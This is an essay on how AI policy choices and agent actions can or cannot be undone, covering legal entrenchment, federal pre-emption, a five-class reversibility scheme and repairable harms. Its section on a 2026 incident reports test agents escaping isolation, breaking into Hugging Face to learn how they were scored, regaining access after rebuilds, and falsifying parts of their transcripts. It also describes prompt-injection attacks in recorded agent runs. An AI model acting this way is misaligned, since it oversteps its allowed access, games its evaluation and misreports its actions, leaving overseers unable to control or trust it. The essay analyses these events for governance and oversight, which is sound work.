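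To be able to switch suppliers, an organisation first needs to keep its prompts, records and test cases in formats that any supplier can use. The test cases are especially useful because the organisation can use them to check quickly whether a new model does the job. It can also run a second model on a small share of real work, so that it has a working replacement. Its contract with the main supplier should require notice before a model is retired and help with the move. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice of its final retirement, which is enough time to save conversations but not to rebuild a hospital's procedures.

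The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, makes it easier to switch cloud providers but cannot make the new model behave like the old one. It gives customers of cloud services a right to move their data to another provider, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months, and abolishes switching charges from January 2027.

Fallback drills test whether people can still work without AI. Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots do more manual flying when their workload is low. If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 30, doing one task in five by hand for practice raises the average to 36 minutes. In medicine, such practice may harm patients. At the detection rates of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, examining 20 of every 100 patients without AI would mean finding a large enough polyp in about 1.5 fewer patients. Practising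 on recorded examinations would avoid missing those polyps, though it may not preserve the skill as well.

Changing how people use AI can also help. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than a control group when they later took an exam without it. Another group, who used a version that gave hints instead of answers, did not fall behind. These students were learning the material for the first time, so the experiment shows how to avoid a failure to learn, but not how to keep a skill that people already have.

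A drill also shows how many trained staff an organisation needs to retain. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a day with AI, 300 of them urgent, and a drill shows that an employee can handle 40 a day by hand. The office needs at least eight people who can still work unaided to handle the urgent cases, and a few more to cover absences and train newcomers. A firm that keeps these staff pays wages its competitors save, so few firms will do it voluntarily. For hospitals, power grids and other essential services, a regulator could require a minimum number of such staff and check compliance with an unannounced drill.

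## AI laws and institutions that become hard to change

Entrenchment makes a rule or institution harder to change than it was to adopt. This is a problem for trial-and-error policy because people can notice a mistake and still be unable or unwilling to correct it. For example, a government might require hospitals to keep staff who can work without AI, then decide ten years later that the requirement wastes money. By then, instructors may earn their living by training those staff, inspectors may have jobs enforcing the requirement, and unions may see it as job protection.

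### Rules about changing rules

Formal barriers, such as constitutions, treaties and voting thresholds, are the easiest to see. Suppose 100 legislators disagree about how strict an AI law should be, with one legislator at each point on a scale from 1 (lax) to 100 (strict). If a simple majority decides, they can move any law to the middle of the scale. If a change takes 67 votes, they cannot move a law anywhere from 34 to 67, whether it is fairly lax or fairly strict.

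The next US Congress will face barriers of this kind. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, so even if all Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans to pass an AI law. If President Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

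### Interests, investments and agencies

Laws can also become hard to repeal without any special voting rule. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this functional entrenchment. Politicians can pass policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or hand a decision to a different body. In one of their examples, a law that makes it easier to form a union also creates organisations with members and money to defend that law.

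Levinson and Sachs ask why American public law condemns formal entrenchment but mostly ignores the functional kind, and how to tell functional entrenchment from ordinary politics. The second question has no neat answer. Voters may keep a law for decades because it works, which is not a failure of democracy. It is more worrying when a small group can block a change that most people want.

Small groups often manage this because each member has more at stake. Suppose an AI rule costs each of 50 companies $2 million a year and saves each of 10 million people $20. The public gains $200 million and the companies lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend up to $2 million a year to get rid of the rule, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $20.

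The political scientist Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) why early choices can have lasting effects. His example was an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles at a level that depends largely on the first few draws.

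Pierson took four reasons for this pattern from economics: set-up costs are high, people get better at using what they have, a choice is worth more when others make the same one, and people back whatever they expect to win. He thought politics was even more prone to it than markets, because people who gain power can use it to change the rules in their favour, and voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result.

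The computing threshold that determines which AI developers a law covers may already be getting hard to change. Utah's proposed HB 286 would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, uses the same threshold. Lawmakers could lower it if a model trained with far less computing power turned out to be dangerous, but each law that copies the figure makes it harder to change everywhere at once. Companies will also have planned their training and legal work around it.

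Agencies also defend the laws they carry out. *A Republic of Statutes*, a book by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, argues that successful social movements can produce statutes almost as entrenched as a constitution. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), an essay on the book, says this account includes the agencies that carry out such laws. An AI agency would have officials who know its rules well and whose careers depend on them. Their expertise would help the agency notice when a rule has failed, but may also make them reluctant to admit it.

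### Federal law against state law

Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, could affect AI policy more than almost any single safety rule because it would prevent states from trying out their own rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

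Trump then tried to do part of this without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also told agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that had no such laws or signed a binding promise not to enforce them during the grant period.

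An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can discourage states from passing one. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in a letter that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and the bill might have failed without it.

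In June 2026, a House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed pre-empting state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers objected. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from that broader draft. The act would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which were the main subjects of Utah's bill.

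By early December Congress had not passed any such law. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, was revising it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the change. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a privacy advocate at a panel on 1 December did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and that Fiefia was not confident a comprehensive one could pass in that time.

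How hard it would be to restore a state's power to regulate AI depends on what took it away:

| What blocks the state law | What it takes to remove the block |
|---|---|
| Executive order | A new order from this president or a later one |
| Condition on a federal grant | The agency drops it, a court strikes it down or the state gives up the money |
| Policy statement by a federal agency | The agency withdraws it or a court rejects its reasoning |
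| Act of Congress | A new act, with the president's signature or two thirds of each house |
| Ruling that the law burdens trade between states | A higher court or an act of Congress that permits such laws |
| Ruling that the law violates free speech | A narrower law, a higher court or a constitutional amendment |

Most of the federal action so far belongs near the top of this table. The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The free-speech barrier is harder to remove. Federal courts have already blocked laws in Hawaii and California against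 deceptive AI-made election material because the laws might also suppress parody and satire (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026).

### Source code in trade agreements

A treaty can limit AI rules its negotiators never considered. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, bars each country from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for allowing the sale or use of software from another member. A regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure.

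A government could therefore probably examine a foreign AI system after an accident. Requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before selling anything would be much riskier legally. The clause may matter less for AI than for ordinary software, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and it is unclear whether weights count as source code. A government could also avoid the problem by testing how the model behaves without looking at its code.

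All three countries would have to agree to amend the treaty to remove the clause. One country could instead leave with six months' notice, but it would give up the rest of the agreement too. The United States stopped supporting similar clauses in World Trade Organization talks in October 2023, but this did not change the clause it had already signed.

### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies can use their revenue to influence the people who write the rules. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million for Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

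Companies also lobby with estimates and draft laws. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, calculated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from his assumption that AI would be adopted faster. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft of a law that would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company that sincerely wants regulation can still gain if lawmakers adopt a threshold it proposed.

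These companies sometimes want different policies, which makes it harder for them to entrench one. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without first passing a rigorous federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Industry lobbying has also failed at times. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

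Congress could pass an ordinary law requiring political groups to disclose more about their donors. Limiting their independent spending would be far harder, because the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* treats such spending by companies as protected speech. The Court would have to overrule that decision, or two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states would have to approve a constitutional amendment. Voters can act much sooner by removing the politicians whom the money helped. But both sides in the AI dispute have supported candidates from both parties, so the Democratic victory in November does not show how much their money achieved.

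### Public commitments to data centres

Governments that attract data centres make commitments that last much longer than a generation of AI models. Under a 2023 Virginia law, companies that invest and hire enough can keep a sales-tax exemption on data-centre equipment until as late as 2050. A later legislature can repeal an exemption, but if the state has also promised it in a contract, companies may sue for compensation. Repeal is also less attractive once the state has buildings, power lines and tax revenue that depend on the industry.

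Power supply can create the longest commitments. Suppose an electricity company builds a $2 billion plant for a data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years, but the data centre has a contract for only 15. If the data centre leaves when its contract ends, other customers will probably have to pay the remaining $1 billion. This gives the electricity regulator a reason to keep the data centre in business, even if the regulator no longer thinks the project was wise. The regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring the data centre to guarantee the full cost before construction starts.

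A bill that cleared the House on 1 December 2026 would make it harder to stop energy projects through the courts. It would set deadlines for environmental reviews and limit when, and for how long, people can challenge a project's approval, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Trump has said he will sign it. If a community discovers a problem after the deadline for lawsuits, repealing the law would not necessarily reopen the approval.

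States still have considerable power to prevent new commitments. Trump's executive order tells officials not to propose pre-empting state laws on data-centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. An industry that grows without much regulation can create opponents as well as defenders, and data centres have become unpopular enough to affect elections. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

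### Europe and Colorado loosen their laws

Europe's experience with its AI Act suggests that AI rules do not quickly become hard to relax. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later.

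In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these duties, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It took effect six days before the first deadline and moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

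Colorado went further and replaced its AI Act before it took effect. The act, passed in May 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers first postponed its start from February to June 2026. Trump's executive order singled out the law for criticism, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department later sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

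These cases show that lawmakers can loosen AI rules quickly, but both involved duties that had not yet taken effect. Few companies had finished adapting to them, no established group of auditors made a living from them, and nobody had yet won a discrimination case under Colorado's rules. Most of the forces that Pierson described had not yet begun to operate, so the same changes might have been much harder after ten years of enforcement.

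A late postponement can also make the next deadline less credible. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing over a competitor that waited. Both now have a reason to put off preparing for December 2027 in case that date moves too.

### Whether tightening is as easy

States pass new AI restrictions fairly often. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half restrict or require labels on deceptive AI-made campaign material. The EU's Omnibus loosened deadlines but also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

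Most people recognise these harms immediately, and few companies want to defend them in public. Rules for developers of advanced AI have been harder to pass, as Utah's bill and the long stalemate in Congress show. Lawmakers can delay a duty just by agreeing on a new date, but to create one they must agree on who has to do what, how to check compliance and what the penalties are. So rules aimed at rare and severe harms are probably harder to tighten than to loosen, even though rules on visible harms are often tightened.

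In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI could change completely in the several years Congress can take to act. He writes that many safety advocates, including his company, had therefore concentrated on policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws. These policies are meant to create option value, since a government that knows what developers are doing can decide later whether to restrict them. This approach fails if the government learns of a danger and still cannot pass a law.

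### Fears of two kinds of mistake

Opponents of regulation fear that a bad restriction will outlive the reason for it. The Jones Act of 1920, for example, requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be built in the United States and owned and crewed by Americans. Economists have criticised its costs for decades, but shipyards and maritime unions defend it, and it is still law. Audit firms could similarly defend an AI testing rule, especially if the companies they inspect pay them. Large developers might support it too, because they can afford the tests more easily than small competitors.

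Some proposed AI restrictions have no end date. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A later Congress could repeal it, since no Congress can bind the next through an ordinary law. But 41 senators could normally block repeal, even if most people had come to think such systems could be built safely.

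Supporters of regulation fear the opposite mistake of waiting too long. If governments leave AI alone for several years, AI companies may become so rich, and so many jobs, pensions and public services may depend on them, that no government dares to regulate them. Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what users post, had few powerful defenders when it passed. Some of the world's largest companies later grew under its protection. Politicians of both parties have tried to cut it back with little success, though many people outside the industry also defend it as a protection for free speech.

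The two fears rest on different assumptions about which kind of bad policy is harder to correct. Suppose a bad restriction does 10 units of harm a year and has a 25 per cent chance of repeal at the end of each year. It will last four years on average and do 40 units of harm. If a bad permissive policy also does 10 units of harm a year but has only a 10 per cent chance of correction, it will last ten years on average and do 100 units. It would be the worse mistake even if it did only half as much harm each year. If the probabilities were swapped, the restriction would be worse. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, and the cases from Europe and Colorado provide evidence about only one of them.

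The calculation also assumes that the damage stops when the law changes. That is roughly true of a rule about labelling chatbots, but not of a ban that kept a useful medical AI system from patients, or of a permissive law under which a developer published dangerous weights. Either law could be easy to repeal and still have done irreversible harm, and in the case of the weights, that harm might be catastrophic.

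### Expiry dates, reviews and federal minimums

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of a US law ordinarily need 60 Senate votes to repeal it, but if the law has a sunset clause, its supporters need 60 votes to renew it.

Suppose the permissive policy in the example is a federal law that blocks state rules and expires after three years. If Congress never renews it, the law will last 2.7 years on average, because it may be repealed sooner, and its expected cost falls from 100 to 27. If Congress renews it three times out of four, the expected cost is about 60. Renewal at that rate removes almost half the benefit of the expiry date.

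Renewal can easily become routine. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave investigators broad access to business records. Congress set that power to expire at the end of 2005 but kept renewing it until 2020. A law can also lapse even when most legislators support it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 while Congress was deadlocked over the budget. The draft Great American AI Act would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

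An expiry date can also come too late. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed pre-emption. States would regain their powers when it expired, but developers would have had three years to release models, sign contracts and gain political allies. States that had stopped hiring AI experts would have to start again.

A review date is a weaker device. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law and report on it by August 2029 and every four years after that, but nobody has to act on the report. The Omnibus came before that evaluation. A review is more useful if the law defines in advance what evidence would count as failure and makes some change take effect automatically unless the legislature votes against it.

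A federal minimum lets states pass stricter rules than federal law but not weaker ones. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that Amodei proposed such a minimum in November 2026, and that he also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the safety rules. If Congress set the minimum too low, states could correct the mistake without waiting for it to act.

A federal minimum that states can exceed has weaknesses. It can be hard to tell whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. For example, one state might demand yearly audits by firms that the developers choose, while federal law demands an audit by a government agency every two years. A court might take years to decide which is more protective. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which is CCIA's main complaint. And states could test only whether stricter rules work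 better. If the federal rule is already too strict, no state could show that a looser one would be enough.

### Entrenchment on purpose

People sometimes want a rule to be hard to change. A constitution protects free speech and elections because a government might be tempted to suspend them just when they matter most. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why political actors accept such limits, since a constitution cannot enforce itself. They probably do so largely because of the same informal forces that protect a bad law, such as groups that benefit from it and people who have planned their lives around it.

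A protection strong enough to restrain a bad government also restrains a good one. The free-speech rules that would stop a government from banning criticism also blocked the election laws in Hawaii and California. For AI, the case for entrenching ways to correct mistakes is stronger than the case for entrenching technical details. A legislature could make it hard to abolish incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the right to challenge decisions in court, while letting an agency make yearly adjustments to a figure such as 10^26 operations. Companies would then lobby the agency over the figure, so the agency would need to publish its reasons and the legislature would need the power to overrule it.

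## Actions by AI agents that can and cannot be undone

An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or paying bills. It can take hundreds of actions before anyone checks the first one, and some of those may already be impossible to undo.

### Rollback, compensation and disclosure

The simplest way to undo an action is rollback, which means restoring a saved earlier state. If an agent deletes a paragraph, someone with yesterday's copy can put it back. Where rollback isn't possible, a further action, such as a refund, may make up for the first. The payment still happened, and the customer may have gone without the money for a week, but both sides accept the refund as close enough to undoing the payment.

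Some actions by AI agents cannot be undone, such as sending a secret to an outsider. Once the outsider has read it, nobody can make them forget it. Deleting the message only prevents other people from reading it.

Programmers worked on compensation long before AI agents existed. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful actions by agents, mentions the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

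SagaLLM, a 2025 system, has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the job. *POLAR* objects that people can check a rollback in this kind of system only after it has run. By then they may have paid an unexpected cancellation fee.

Restoring an AI agent to an earlier state does not undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's own state, such as the text it is working from, and the state of the world. An operator can always restore the agent's state by removing the latest text, but can restore the world only in part. Confusing the two can make matters worse. For example, if an agent crashes after paying a bill and its operator restores it to the moment before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again.

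### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is saved, the user can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
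| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone |

If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An action the software doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless a trusted description of the tool supports a lower class.

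Suppose a company's AI agent reads an invoice, corrects a figure in the budget file, pays the supplier $4,000 and emails the supplier to confirm. By mistake, it attaches a document containing the password to the company's accounting system. The user then discovers that the company had already paid the invoice.

Reading the invoice was R0. The file edit was R1 if the software kept the previous version, the user has permission to restore it, and no outsider saw or acted on the new figure. But if a colleague has added a row since the edit, restoring the whole file would delete that row, so it would be better to correct only the figure.

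The payment was R2 if the supplier has agreed to refund duplicates for a small fixed fee, R3 if the bank has to investigate, and R4 if the supplier was a fraudster who has disappeared with the money.

The email was R4 even without the attachment, because it gave information to an outsider. The user can send a correction, but the supplier may already have read the first message. Exposing the password was also R4. Changing it prevents further use of the old password but doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it. The user should therefore change the password before dealing with the refund.

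If a single tool did all of this in one step, the whole step would be R4 and the agent could not take it alone. With separate tools, the user could let the agent edit files freely, give it a budget for payments and approve each outside email.

The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. A polite email to a supplier is R4, while a mistaken payment of $4 million may be R2. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want operators to use the classes alongside limits based on severity.

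### What the tests found

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help assign draft classes to 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in class R0. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and 49 restorable or compensable. These are counts of tools, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and classified 148 of them. Only 75 of those classes matched the draft, and 67 were higher than the draft. Of the 31 tools with the draft label "restorable", only one kept it. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Operators should therefore check a claim that an action is restorable before relying on it.

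Even a successful restoration can erase later work. In one experiment, someone else edited a file after an agent had, and restoring the complete saved copy erased the later edit in all eight cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's change. It preserved the other person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a human when both had changed the same line.

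A database test had a similar result. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the experimenters then deleted the table. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, but the new row was gone. This would have passed as a perfect recovery in a check that only compared the database with its starting state.

Whether people can undo an action may also depend on their software. When the experimenters closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. Closing a tab therefore can't be classified as either reversible or irreversible in every case.

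Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions to make the agent do something harmful. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks each to a particular action. Their rules would have required approval before that action in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before an agent changed anything. The difference was entirely due to treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can reveal information in the address it requests.

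The rules would also have interrupted a lot of ordinary work. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval, compared with 118 under the simpler rule. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

The recordings can't show how users would have answered the requests or whether the rules would have prevented any harm. The file and database experiments used small artificial examples, and no two people made changes at the same time. The software only classifies actions, so someone still has to make the backup and check that it works.

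### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI was scoring the test.

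Hugging Face noticed the intrusion fairly quickly. The agents broke into its systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reported that the company had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days after that disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

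OpenAI had received several earlier warnings, according to its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not recognise the board's significance |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
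| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in its own systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and at first nobody connected the two events. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which helped the companies realise they were probably looking at the same attack.

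OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI could stop the agents because their models ran on its own computers. By 23 July, its teams had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The attack had wound down much earlier, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why those runs ended, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it can't take credit for stopping it then.

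Rebuilding a system did not always keep the agents out. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a new version. Less than two days later, agents had used another weakness in it to reach the internet. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent does not remove what it has stored for others to find. If an agent had copied its own model to computers outside OpenAI's control, stopping the original would not have stopped the copy.

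### Restored systems and exposed information

The companies could repair the affected computers. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

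Recovery was easier because the agents were looking for information and had little reason to destroy anything. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's detailed report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If an attacker had deleted the backups, Hugging Face might have been able to restore much less.

The companies could not undo the disclosures. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and obtained credentials and some internal data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions for cyber tests.

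OpenAI can delete the copies it finds on its own systems. But the agents also placed some private data, partly in encrypted form, in public repositories where strangers could have copied it.

How much an exposure matters depends on whether anyone can replace the information. A company can issue a new password in minutes, which makes the stolen one useless. Replacing a cyber test whose answers have leaked takes longer, because someone has to write new questions. Private source code is harder to replace, because the company still depends on it and anyone with a copy can keep searching it for weaknesses.

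Most of this account comes from the two companies. The METR and Redwood researchers studied the agents' behaviour, and their remit did not include checking OpenAI's response or the claims in its report. Neither company has an interest in exaggerating what remained exposed. However, the companies investigated separately at first, and the matching credentials are good evidence that they had found parts of the same attack.

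The other two incidents of 2026 also raise questions about disclosure. An AI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. In cases like these, the people responsible can shut off the agent's access and repair any settings it changed, but they can't reverse the disclosure of any files it read. If those files include a patient's medical history, the patient can't replace it as they would a password.

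The next step in these cases is to establish where the information went. If it reached only the agent's temporary memory and the developer's records, deleting those may prevent further harm. If the agent sent it to another service, someone has to find and delete that copy too. A developer that keeps complete records of its tests can tell the affected organisation what the agent opened and where it sent the contents, but only if the developer notices that its test has reached a real organisation and admits it.

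### When there are too many actions to reverse

An action that is easy to reverse once may be hard to reverse many times. On 19 July, the agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. If each one took 20 minutes to replace, one person would need about eight working weeks to replace them all. An attacker could use each secret until someone replaced it.

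People also have to work out what happened before they can reverse it. Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company says took hours instead of the usual days. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data.

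The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The researchers saw only small falsifications. Falsification on a larger scale could lead an operator to try to reverse actions that never took place and to miss actions that did.

Restoring an entire system from a backup can make it unnecessary to reverse each of the agent's actions, but it also erases everything other people have done since the backup. A server that only processes other people's files may lose almost nothing this way, but losing two days of legitimate changes to a hospital's records or a bank's accounts could be worse than many of the agent's mistakes.

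An operator can plan for this by limiting how many changes an agent makes before someone checks them. Suppose a company's staff can reverse 200 changes a day, and the company wants to recover from any failure within five days of noticing it. Staff can reverse 1,000 changes in that time. If the company usually notices a problem after two days, it should let its agents make no more than 500 changes a day. If it takes eight days, as OpenAI's alert did after the break-in began, the limit falls to 125 a day. These limits assume that staff can reverse each change separately, and they should be lower if later changes build on earlier ones.

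## Which present harms to people can be repaired

If an AI agent damages a company's files, the company can often restore them from a backup, but people who lose money, work or a relative have no equivalent. Developers and governments can still correct an AI system so that it harms fewer people later, but even a complete correction may restore nothing to those it has already harmed.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 kinds of harm and treats reversibility and duration as separate properties that affect how serious a harm is. That makes sense because the same kind of harm can be easy to repair for one person and impossible for another. If a benefit is wrongly refused, someone with savings may be inconvenienced for a few weeks, while someone without savings may lose their home.

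| Harm | What the person can get back | What others can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful automated decision | The benefit or loan, if someone reviews the case in time | The rule or model behind the decision |
| Financial loss | The money, if someone who can pay is liable | The product, or the payment system that let a fraud through |
| Intimate deepfake | Removal of the copies that someone can find | The image generator, if its provider still controls it |
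| Death or self-harm linked to a chatbot | After a death, nothing, though the family may get money | The chatbot's behaviour and who may use it |
| Lost job | Income support and perhaps another job | Retraining and hiring policy |
| Personal data used in training | Deletion of the record, and occasionally of the model | How developers collect data for the next model |

### Refunds and appeals

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow that. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees. The repair was nearly complete because Moffatt had a screenshot of the mistake and the company could easily pay.

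Fraud victims are usually worse off, because the person who owes them money has disappeared. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the UK, up to £85,000 a claim. The rule covers victims fooled by a cloned voice on the phone. The fraudster still has the money, but the loss falls on banks, which can afford it and have a reason to block similar transfers.

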